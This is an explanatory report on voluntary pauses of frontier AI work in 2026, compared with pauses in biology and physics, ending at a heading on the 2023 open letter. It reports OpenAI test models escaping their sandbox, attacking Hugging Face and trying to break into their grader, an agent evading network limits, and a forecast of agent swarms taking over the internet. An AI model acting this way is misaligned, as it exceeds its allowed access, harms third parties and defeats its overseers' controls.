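# Voluntary pauses on AI research requested by developers or their own staff

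## What is a voluntary pause on AI research, and what can be paused?

A voluntary pause on AI research is a developer's decision to stop or delay some of its AI work when no law requires it to. The developers concerned are the few companies that build frontier models, which are models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. In 2026 two of them, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), held back parts of their work to give safety and security measures time to catch up. When a developer announces a pause, it may be pausing only a single training run or one category of computing jobs while its other work continues. The effect of a pause therefore depends on which stage of development it covers.

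### The stages of building a frontier model

Frontier models pass through roughly six stages: research experiments, pretraining, post-training, evaluation, internal deployment and public release. This order is simplified, because companies test models during training as well as after it, and use one generation of models while they build the next. Most of the stages are usually under way at once.

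In research experiments, staff test algorithms, data and model designs, mostly on small models, to learn what is worth repeating at full size. Stopping these experiments eventually cuts off the supply of ideas for later models, but does not change the models a company already has. The experiments are also awkward to stop because they consist of many small jobs. One way to limit them is a research compute cap, which restricts the computing power a company may spend on AI research and development. OpenAI came close to pausing this stage in July 2026. As the company recounted in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it halted frontier model inference (running trained models rather than training them) in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Staff then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide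 which could safely resume.

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. It occupies a very large number of chips for a long time and has a definite start date, so it is a natural stage to postpone. In late 2026, Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Rojas reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) that the company's current models remained available to customers. A developer that postpones pretraining can generally still improve the models it has already pretrained and continue its experiments. When the run does begin, it may use better methods than it would have on the original date.

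Post-training is the training after pretraining that shapes how a model behaves and what it can do. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Models trained to work as agents run code and use tools during these tasks, so developers confine them to "sandboxes", computing environments isolated from other networks. OpenAI counted its frontier reinforcement learning runs among its highest-risk workloads, because they can combine advanced capabilities with access to tools and sensitive systems. In its first pause of 2026, the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while smaller training runs continued. It did not mention pretraining. Such a pause can leave a developer with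 a powerful pretrained model that it has not yet turned into a capable agent.

Evaluation is the testing of what a model can do and whether it behaves as its developer intends. A halt here has an obvious drawback, since tests supply the evidence on which a company would decide to pause or to resume. But tests can be dangerous in themselves. OpenAI was testing the capabilities of two models in July 2026 when they escaped onto the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). The incident behind OpenAI's second pause also occurred in a test: on 20 September an agent working on an information-search task found a way to send queries to a public chatbot, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026). OpenAI dealt with the dilemma partly by sequencing.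 When stricter security rules left many workloads of Astra, a model it had not yet released, at a standstill, it moved safety and alignment work into the new secure environments first. (Alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as intended and respond to human oversight.)

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the public can use it. Employees have the model write code, run experiments and analyse results. Suspending this use deprives the company of that work, but outsiders may not notice. During the second pause, Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness for self-improving AI at OpenAI, said in a post quoted by Kahn that "all inference for our most capable models" remained stopped. This measure is broad because without inference a model cannot work, take tests or undergo reinforcement learning, which requires it to attempt tasks.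 OpenAI later announced that it was resuming both reinforcement learning and internal use, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

Public release is the last stage a company can pause. Withholding a model from customers keeps it from people who would misuse it and costs the company revenue, but every earlier stage can continue. The company may gain research capacity, because it can use the chips that would have served customers for other work.

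### Recursive self-improvement

A developer worried mainly about misuse can sensibly pause at release, because criminals cannot use a model that only the developer's employees can access. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for handling severe risks, follows much of this reasoning. The April 2025 version requires OpenAI to sufficiently reduce the associated risks before deploying a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold. Only models that reach the higher "Critical" threshold also require safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them.

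Recursive self-improvement (RSI) weakens the case for pausing only the release of models. RSI is the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, which then do the same. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence. Anthropic uses the term for the end point of this process, an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the company wrote that "we are not there yet" and that this outcome is not inevitable, but that it already delegates a growing share of AI development to AI.

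The worry is that speedups in AI development would compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one generation of models takes twelve months to build and that each generation cuts the time needed for the next by a third. Successive models would then take 12, 8, 5.3 and 3.6 months, and an endless series of them would fit into three years. Real development would run into limits long before that, above all the supply of chips, since faster research does not by itself produce more computing power. But even a few such generations could leave the people responsible for testing and oversight with much less time per model than they have now.

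The loop in which AI models help build their successors runs through research experiments, training and internal deployment, none of which requires a public release. A company could therefore withhold a model from every customer and still use it at full speed to build the next one. To slow the loop, a developer has to act before release. It could limit research compute, postpone training, or restrict what its own staff do with a new model. One proposed restriction is a fixed waiting period after training, during which the company may not use the new model to improve future models.

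It is uncertain how far AI research has already been automated. By OpenAI's own count, reported by Fortune (2026), its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday in mid-August 2026. This figure does not measure how much faster the research went, since a day of agent work may be worth much more or much less than a scientist's day. The company also said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and was making strong progress toward an automated researcher by March 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that internal results led him to strongly expect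 that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement.

These people see evidence that outsiders do not, and they also work for companies that profit when investors believe in rapid progress. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who found "some marketing" in Anthropic's account, alongside "a lot of very sincere beliefs". Those beliefs matter for understanding the pauses, whether or not they are correct. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that his first reason for slowing down was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI.

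### Who asks, and whom they ask

A company can pause its own work without anyone else's agreement, but it alone bears the losses while its rivals carry on. In an August 2026 post that ABC News quoted, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on shared safety standards, but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime".

Employees who want their employer to pause have less power than the developer itself. They can argue, refuse particular work, resign or go public, but they normally cannot halt a training run on their own authority. A developer can also ask governments to slow every developer. If governments agree, its competitors slow down too, so it gives up less of its competitive position than it would by pausing alone. That makes the request easier to make, but also easier to suspect of self-interest. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's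 advocacy of regulation has brought accusations of "regulatory capture", the bending of rules to suit the companies they govern.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the best-known staff appeal of that year, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that would make it possible to pace automated AI development deliberately. It did not ask for a pause, and it was not addressed to the signers' employers. The July statement carries the names of 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including senior figures such as Amodei and Pachocki. One signer, John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, also personally asked the laboratories to start designing such tools voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

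### Pause, delay, pacing and conditional promise

In the narrow sense, a company pauses when it interrupts work that is running or due to run until some condition holds. In OpenAI's second pause, for example, the company said it would resume training after confirming that it had closed the gap in its network restrictions and doing further red-teaming (attacking its own system to find weaknesses). Training restarted on 1 October after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

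A delay postpones work that has not yet begun. Anthropic, for example, delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, with a target month but no fixed date. A delay also counts as a voluntary pause in the broad sense, and commentators use the two words loosely. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes a delay, while a post on the forum LessWrong by StanislavKrym (2026) is titled *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei would presumably object to the word "paused", since the essay that announced the postponement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

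Amodei advocates pacing, which means slowing the rate at which AI capabilities improve without halting all development. Under pacing, companies continue to train models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. Pacing is a policy for a whole period, and a developer might carry it out through several short delays, a compute cap, or longer testing of each model. It is harder to observe than the postponement of a named training run, because an outsider has to judge whether the company's progress is slower than it would otherwise have been.

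In a conditional promise, or if-then commitment, a developer agrees to do something, such as pausing, if a model reaches a stated level of capability or risk. Making the promise does not itself stop any work. OpenAI's Critical threshold is a promise of this type, and it took effect in August 2026. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra. OpenAI's framework required safeguards that were not all ready, so the company said it would slow development of the model until they were. It would also pause internal activities that did not meet stricter security rules. The effect of a conditional promise also depends on who judges whether the condition is met. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal group of the company's leaders recommends safeguards, and its leadership may accept or reject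 the advice.

### The boundary with compulsion

A government order can take a model out of use much as a company's own decision can, but the resulting pause is not voluntary. On 12 June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic, on national security grounds, to block all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models released three days earlier. The ban extended to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin with AFP, AP and Reuters, 2026). Anthropic then disabled both models for every customer. The order did not literally require this, but the company explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it saw no other way to ensure compliance. It disputed the grounds for the order but accepted that the government should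 be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent statutory process.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick rescinded the export controls on 30 June after Anthropic had added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Bove reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) that the company had restored global access to Fable 5. The government chose when the episode began and ended, so although it resembled a pause in public release to customers, it is not evidence of how much restraint Anthropic would exercise on its own.

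### Timeline of 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Anthropic changes its safety policy and drops its unilateral commitments to pause |
| July | Employees of frontier AI companies publish the statement *Pacing the Frontier* |
| Late July to August | OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks |
| September | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training of its most advanced models for a second time |
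| 30 November | Amodei proposes five principles for frontier AI legislation |
| 30 November | Amodei announces that Anthropic has delayed its next pretraining run from November to January |

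## What happened when scientists in other fields paused their own work?

Biologists have twice agreed to pause some of their own experiments while they considered whether the work was safe, first on genetic engineering in 1974 and then on bird flu in 2012. Both pauses appear to have held, but the researchers who paused also had a large say in when the work would resume, and critics have objected to that ever since. In 1939, a few physicists tried to keep findings on nuclear fission out of print, but their first attempt failed.

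### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1975

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In the early 1970s researchers learned to cut DNA with enzymes, attach a piece to a plasmid (a small loop of DNA that copies itself inside bacteria) and let the bacteria copy the combined DNA. They mostly used *E. coli*, which commonly lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. A harmful gene might therefore spread well beyond the laboratory.

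In June 1971 Robert Pollack, a young researcher at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, phoned the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and urged him not to put genes from a tumour-causing virus into *E. coli*. Berg agreed months later to postpone the experiment, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. In 1973 scientists at a conference on nucleic acids asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards of the new methods, and Berg chaired the committee that took up the question.

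In July 1974, the committee's eleven members published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), in which they asked scientists throughout the world to join them in "voluntarily deferring" two types of experiment. The first was constructing plasmids that could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second was joining DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. They recommended only careful thought for a broader class of work, inserting animal DNA into bacteria. Several signers, including Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had helped develop the technique and so were restricting their own work.

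The committee could not force anyone to defer their work. It asked for the deferral to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or developed adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading, but it set no end date and no test for either condition. To help bring the deferral to an end, it asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee to study the risks and write guidelines. It also called for an international meeting early the next year. The signers acknowledged that they were acting on potential rather than demonstrated risk, and that some worthwhile experiments would be postponed or perhaps abandoned.

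Many scientists protested, but both the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* and Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, state that researchers universally observed the moratorium. Berg and Maxine Singer, who helped to organise the meeting that followed, do not describe any monitoring, so their statement is best read as meaning that no breach became known.

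The meeting took place seven months after the letter, in February 1975, at the Asilomar conference centre in California. About 150 people attended. Most were scientists from the United States, but companies and government agencies also sent representatives, and 16 journalists came, according to *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025). The participants had to decide whether to end the pause and, if so, on what terms.

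*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reports that participants agreed most recombinant DNA work should go ahead under containment that matched its estimated risk. It set out four levels of containment. Physical containment would include safety cabinets and air locks. The participants placed more weight on biological barriers: bacteria too delicate to survive outside a laboratory, and plasmids and viruses that could not move into other hosts. Researchers were already developing these and expected them to make experiments safer by "many orders of magnitude".

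| Level | Example of work | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Combining DNA from bacteria that exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Combining DNA from bacteria that do not ordinarily exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth, access for laboratory staff only, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
| Moderate | Putting animal-virus DNA into bacteria | Gloves, negative air pressure, hosts and carriers of DNA that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
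| High | Making the more virulent human pathogens resistant to useful antibiotics | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste, rigorously tested hosts and carriers |

The moratorium continued for three kinds of experiments that the participants thought existing facilities could not contain: cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, cloning toxin genes, and growing cultures of more than ten litres whose products might harm people, animals or plants.

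The scientists had little new evidence about the hazards when they made this decision. Berg and Singer acknowledge that there were few data for a defensible judgment, and the 1975 statement called the estimation of risk "difficult and intuitive at first". The case for resuming rested mainly on the other condition in the 1974 letter, a way to prevent spread, and even that depended partly on safer bacteria that were not yet available. Because of this uncertainty, the participants started with strict rules that they expected to revise as knowledge improved.

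NIH issued guidelines in 1976 that prohibited some lines of research and required rigorous containment for others. It gradually relaxed these rules. By 1995, Berg and Singer wrote, most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and nobody had documented a hazard to public health from the technology. The scientists who had seen no danger were probably right, though they could not have proved it in 1974.

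Political conflict over the research continued after the pause, with legislators wanting to control it and some activists wanting to ban it. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to call the moratorium "a silly emotional response", and Berg told a senator that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous", according to the magazine Distillations. Congress ultimately did not pass restrictive legislation, which Berg and Singer count among the benefits of having acted early.

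Critics complained that the organisers had kept the agenda too narrow. The meeting dealt with accidents and left out biological weapons, gene therapy, genetic screening and the environmental effects of modified crops. Berg and Singer reply that the organisers narrowed it deliberately, because time was short and many of those applications were still speculative. A related objection concerns who attended. An article republished in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) calls a group dominated by scientists "too self-interested and unrepresentative" to decide the wider questions that gene editing now raises.

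Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, argued that the public trusted the scientists because they had raised the alarm themselves, despite their interest in continuing the work, and because journalists could report everything. He also wrote that the participants had a stake in the science moving forward and in not leaving the rules to others. This supports part of the critics' charge, because the scientists' interests favoured a short pause followed by rules they could work under, which is roughly what they got.

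### The H5N1 influenza pause, 2012 to 2013

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that can kill people but has not spread easily among them. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, produced altered versions that could spread between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu behaves in mammals. That December, on the advice of its biosecurity board, the US government urged the journals *Science* and *Nature* to remove key details from the teams' papers in case someone misused the information.

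On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause. CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012) reports that they would do no research that led to H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals, and no experiments with the live viruses that had already spread between ferrets. The pause did not cover publication, and research on naturally occurring H5N1 viruses continued.

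The researchers said they wanted time to explain the benefits of their work, describe their precautions and let governments review their policies. None of these aims required anyone to show that the benefits exceeded the risks. Fouchier acknowledged that he and the other initiators had worried a government might stop the research. The choice of 60 days reflected a similar concern. Anthony Fauci, whose NIH institute had funded both ferret studies, said researchers feared an open-ended moratorium.

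Fauci and the director of NIH promised that US agencies conducting or funding such research would abide by the pause, extending it beyond the people who had signed. Michael Osterholm, a member of the biosecurity board, welcomed the pause but thought it "overambitious" to expect an international plan in 60 days.

The timetable lasted less than a month. On 16 and 17 February, the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together 22 experts, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, who recommended that the pause continue. They set no new end date, CIDRAP News reported in *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012), and the pause would instead last until the relevant authorities had clarified the safety and security conditions for further work. The flu researchers accepted this, which meant that the end of their pause now depended on governments.

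Governments then moved at different speeds. By October, Dutch advisers had judged that enhanced biosafety level 3, the second-highest grade of laboratory containment, was still appropriate, while Canada required level 4, the highest. The United States had not yet published its conditions. Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) argued in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* that it was unreasonable to make researchers wait until every country had decided.

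Their view prevailed on 23 January 2013, when 40 scientists declared the pause over, a little more than a year after it began. Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2013), in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, wrote that the pause's aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others". Researchers with approval from their governments and institutions could restart. Those in countries without a decision should not, which excluded work in the United States and US-funded work abroad. Fouchier planned to resume only the part of his research that NIH did not fund, within weeks, while Kawaoka had to wait, according to CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013). Fouchier thought the US decision might take years more and asked, in WFDD's *Scientists Put An End To Moratorium On Bird Flu Research*, "So, how long do you want us to wait?"

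The critics whom CIDRAP News quoted that day objected to the way the pause ended, and none alleged that a laboratory had broken it. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the decision "premature and irresponsible" because nobody had independently assessed the risks and benefits. He added that scientists and funders with possible conflicts of interest had taken part in the meetings held during the year. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, had made a similar point about the WHO meeting, arguing that how safe is safe enough is a question of values for society, not one for "experts who have a horse in the race". In an editorial, *Nature* agreed that an independent analysis was still missing, but said the pause had led to closer scrutiny of the claimed benefits and better explanations of safety precautions.

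The flu researchers answered that a transmissible virus could also evolve in nature, so the world needed their results to prepare for a pandemic. This is a serious argument for doing the research at some point, but it does not establish that the benefit outweighed the laboratory risk, which an independent assessment would have examined.

The government imposed the next pause and made such an assessment a condition for ending it. In October 2014 the U.S. Government (2014) stopped releasing new funds for projects that it could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. It cited recent biosafety incidents. Agency heads could exempt research that was urgently needed for public health or national security. The pause would end only after the government had reviewed the risks and benefits and adopted a new policy. Officials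 expected this to take less than a year, but it took until December 2017. The government asked researchers who already held federal grants, or who had money from elsewhere, to stop voluntarily.

### The attempt to withhold fission results, 1939 to 1940

Fission, the splitting of an atomic nucleus, can happen in uranium when a neutron strikes the nucleus. Early in 1939 physicists realised that if each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might follow, and perhaps a bomb. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, tried to keep the relevant measurements from Nazi Germany. He did not want to stop the experiments. Under the scheme, physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them. Cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France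 and Denmark would share the manuscripts privately.

Leading American and British physicists agreed, some reluctantly, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. In April 1939 the team cabled that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, since the American press had already reported a related finding from a group in Washington. Szilard replied that this finding was harmless and that the Washington group had promised to cooperate, but Joliot still chose to publish. Weart found that the French also refused because they disliked secrecy, doubted that every laboratory would keep to such a pact, and feared losing credit and the money they needed to develop nuclear power.

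The American physicists then released their own papers. The French measurement of neutrons, published on 22 April, prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official US account of the bomb project, explains Joliot's decision more simply, saying that an American journal had printed one letter before everyone had joined the agreement. In either version, Joliot had reason to think that others were not keeping silent.

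A second attempt succeeded in 1940, after war had begun in Europe. The physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists, which decided whether to withhold them. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually with their original dates, so that authors would not lose credit. Smyth calls the arrangement "purely voluntary" and very successful. Shortly before, Enrico Fermi had agreed to keep secret a measurement showing that carbon was suitable for a reactor. German scientists reached the opposite conclusion and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. The physicists limited who could use their results, but research on fission in the United States continued and soon expanded.

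### How these cases differ from AI

Researchers at RAND, who compared AI with four earlier technologies including genetic engineering, noted that people already use such analogies to justify proposals for governing AI. Berg doubted that the Asilomar approach would work for later controversies such as stem cell research and genetically modified crops, because economic self-interest and ethical conflicts made consensus much harder. He was not writing about AI, but economic self-interest is clearly an obstacle there too.

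Few people had to agree in the earlier cases. The H5N1 pause began with 39 signers, and transmission studies took place in a limited number of countries. AI research as a whole is far larger and more widely spread, but only a few companies can do frontier training. That small number might make a pause among them look feasible, but it does not guarantee agreement. In the fission case, according to Weart, only two groups were measuring the neutrons that mattered, one in Paris and one in New York, and they still could not agree.

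Commercial interests were weaker in 1974. The Asilomar statement noted that the new techniques had no practical application yet, but scientists from Merck, General Electric and Searle attended the conference, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes a tension between safety concerns and commercial hopes from the start of gene cloning. Still, a biologist who waited mainly risked losing time and credit, while an AI company that pauses also risks losing customers and investors to its rivals.

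Much of the money for the biology research came from NIH, which had funded both ferret studies. Its support made the 2012 pause stronger than the signers could have made it alone, and Kawaoka's laboratory stayed idle after the scientists had declared the pause over because NIH had not finished its rules. Even in biology, control over funding had limits, since the government could ask scientists with other sources of money to join its 2014 pause but could not require them to. Companies pay for frontier AI with investment and sales, so no public agency could halt their training by withholding grants.

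Breaches are also harder to detect in AI. The scientists who called the 1974 and 2012 pauses did not arrange inspections, but academic biologists are rewarded mostly for publishing, and a paper on a forbidden experiment would have revealed the breach. This check was imperfect, because someone could have done the work secretly and published after the pause. It is weaker still for an AI company, which can profit from using a model internally without publishing anything. Outsiders learned of the 2026 pauses largely from what the companies and their staff chose to announce.

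## What have AI developers and their staff asked for, and why?

AI developers and their employees have mostly asked for a way for the whole industry to slow down together, which does not yet exist. The biologists who paused their work in 1974 and 2012, by contrast, named the experiments they would defer and then deferred them. In 2023, an open letter asked for an immediate six-month pause on AI, but no leading company agreed to it. AI developers and employees made their largest joint appeal in July 2026, asking only for preparations for a possible slowdown. That September, Amodei argued that the slowdown itself should begin. Critics of the 2026 requests suspect that the leading companies want rules that would keep them ahead.

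### The July 2026 statement

*Pacing the Frontier* starts from the leading companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research. The signers do not know how much this would speed up progress, but they see a real risk that AI systems will improve faster than people can learn to understand or control them. They argue that society may therefore need the option to slow AI development while it addresses new risks, develops security measures and strengthens oversight. In their view, competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down by itself, and nobody has the technical and governance tools to slow all of them at once. The signers therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools.

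That is their only request. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signers and said they did not want a pause. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought the drafters had deliberately separated preparation from action. People could sign even if they believed it was too early to slow down, and without endorsing a particular view of the danger.

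This approach left the request vague. The signers do not describe the tools they want and, according to thezvi's summary of the policy analyst Tim Fist's view, they also offer lawmakers no conclusive evidence of the risk. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, accused them of "softpedaling". He would have asked for the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control. thezvi also preferred that wording, but expected the word "stop" to drive away many signers.

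Some signers added comments that describe the tools in more detail. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted to start with domestic transparency about frontier training, internal deployment and the pace of progress, and then build ways for countries to verify an agreement. Brandon Houghton, also of OpenAI, warned that rules covering only public models could push the most advanced capabilities into private systems that outsiders cannot examine.

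The statement appeared on 28 July with 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. A copy of that day's list of signatories to *Pacing the Frontier* shows 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total was 1,324 on 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*) and later reached 1,386. Besides Amodei and Pachocki, the senior signers included four more of Anthropic's co-founders, OpenAI's chief research officer Mark Chen, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence.

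Support was much lower among ordinary staff. On the first evening, Andrew Trask compared each company's signatures with its number of employees on LinkedIn. His results, which thezvi reproduced, were 9.8 percent of staff at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind. These shares are rough, and staff who did not sign may have agreed, disagreed or never seen the statement.

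OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI added that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival laboratories for talk "overwhelmingly filled with doom" on the day that Meta's chief AI scientist signed the statement, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

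The statement was also less independent of the employers than a staff petition usually is. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. But Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Jasmine Wang coined the word "pacing" while working on safety at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter that Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote after OpenAI had fired them. OpenAI's role in the drafting may help explain why the signers make a request of Washington but not of their employers.

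### Why people signed

The signers' personal comments range from alarm to reluctance. Leo Gao of OpenAI feared an "intelligence explosion", in which AI's ability to create better AI would grow out of control like a nuclear chain reaction, and wanted coordination to slow the race towards it. Micah Carroll thought the world might soon need an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said that safety teams already have to sprint every few months to head off new risks, and that at some point they will meet a problem that takes longer.

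Others saw no emergency. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the pace was dangerous yet, but expected automated research could make it so within a couple of years. Danny Sawyer of Google believed pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good. He signed because he wanted any governments or companies that attempted it anyway to have planned it rather than improvised in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not be "expansive or excessive".

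Staff also disagreed about who should control a pause. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately because she considered the risks too serious to leave to voluntary commitments. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines feared that many proposals for a pause would concentrate control of AI in a few hands, and wanted time to design one that would not. Michael Thiessen of Google proposed working with the Chinese government, which had shown interest in cooperation, but Dylan Moore of OpenAI insisted that the United States keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance.

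Even "slower" meant different things to different people. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate", according to thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Progress would still speed up, but by less than it otherwise would. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at around 40 percent, presumably wanted more than that. The signatures are good evidence that many people in these companies want preparations to begin, but a government can learn very little from them about which slowdown the signers would accept once the tools existed.

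### Amodei's case for slowing now

About six weeks later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei went beyond the statement he had signed and called on developers to improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that using AI to build AI speeds up progress. His second was the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that graded them. The attack did little damage, but Amodei worried about a future swarm of agents with the same faults and greater abilities. He thought that within 6 to 12 months, such a swarm might be able to take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

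That is one person's forecast, and it depends on capabilities continuing to rise faster than developers correct the faults, which is plausible for the near term. Amodei noted that similar but less severe incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic, so one company's carelessness does not explain them.

Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
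2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of this coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic could take only the first step on its own, and that step makes development more visible without slowing it. The second and third steps would limit the speed of development, but they require rivals or governments to agree.

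Amodei believed that if slowing down gained even an extra year or two before models became critically capable, and developers spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He had always asked people who wanted a pause what they would do with the time. In 2023, he wrote, there was no good answer, because the models of that period could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception, manipulation or cyberattacks. He compared studying them to learn about dangerous AI to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models do show the faults that matter, so researchers can examine how those faults arise and test remedies.

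Thomas's comments suggest that researchers might use the time to develop better methods for looking inside models and stronger ways of controlling them, arrange detailed outside audits of individual incidents, give independent auditors practice, and use AI itself to do alignment research. The potential for AI to help with alignment research gives Amodei's argument some extra support, since 2023 models could not have contributed much. thezvi quotes a commentator who used to think slowing down was pointless, but changed his mind after seeing how much agents had sped up the best alignment researchers he knew.

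### The 2023 open letter

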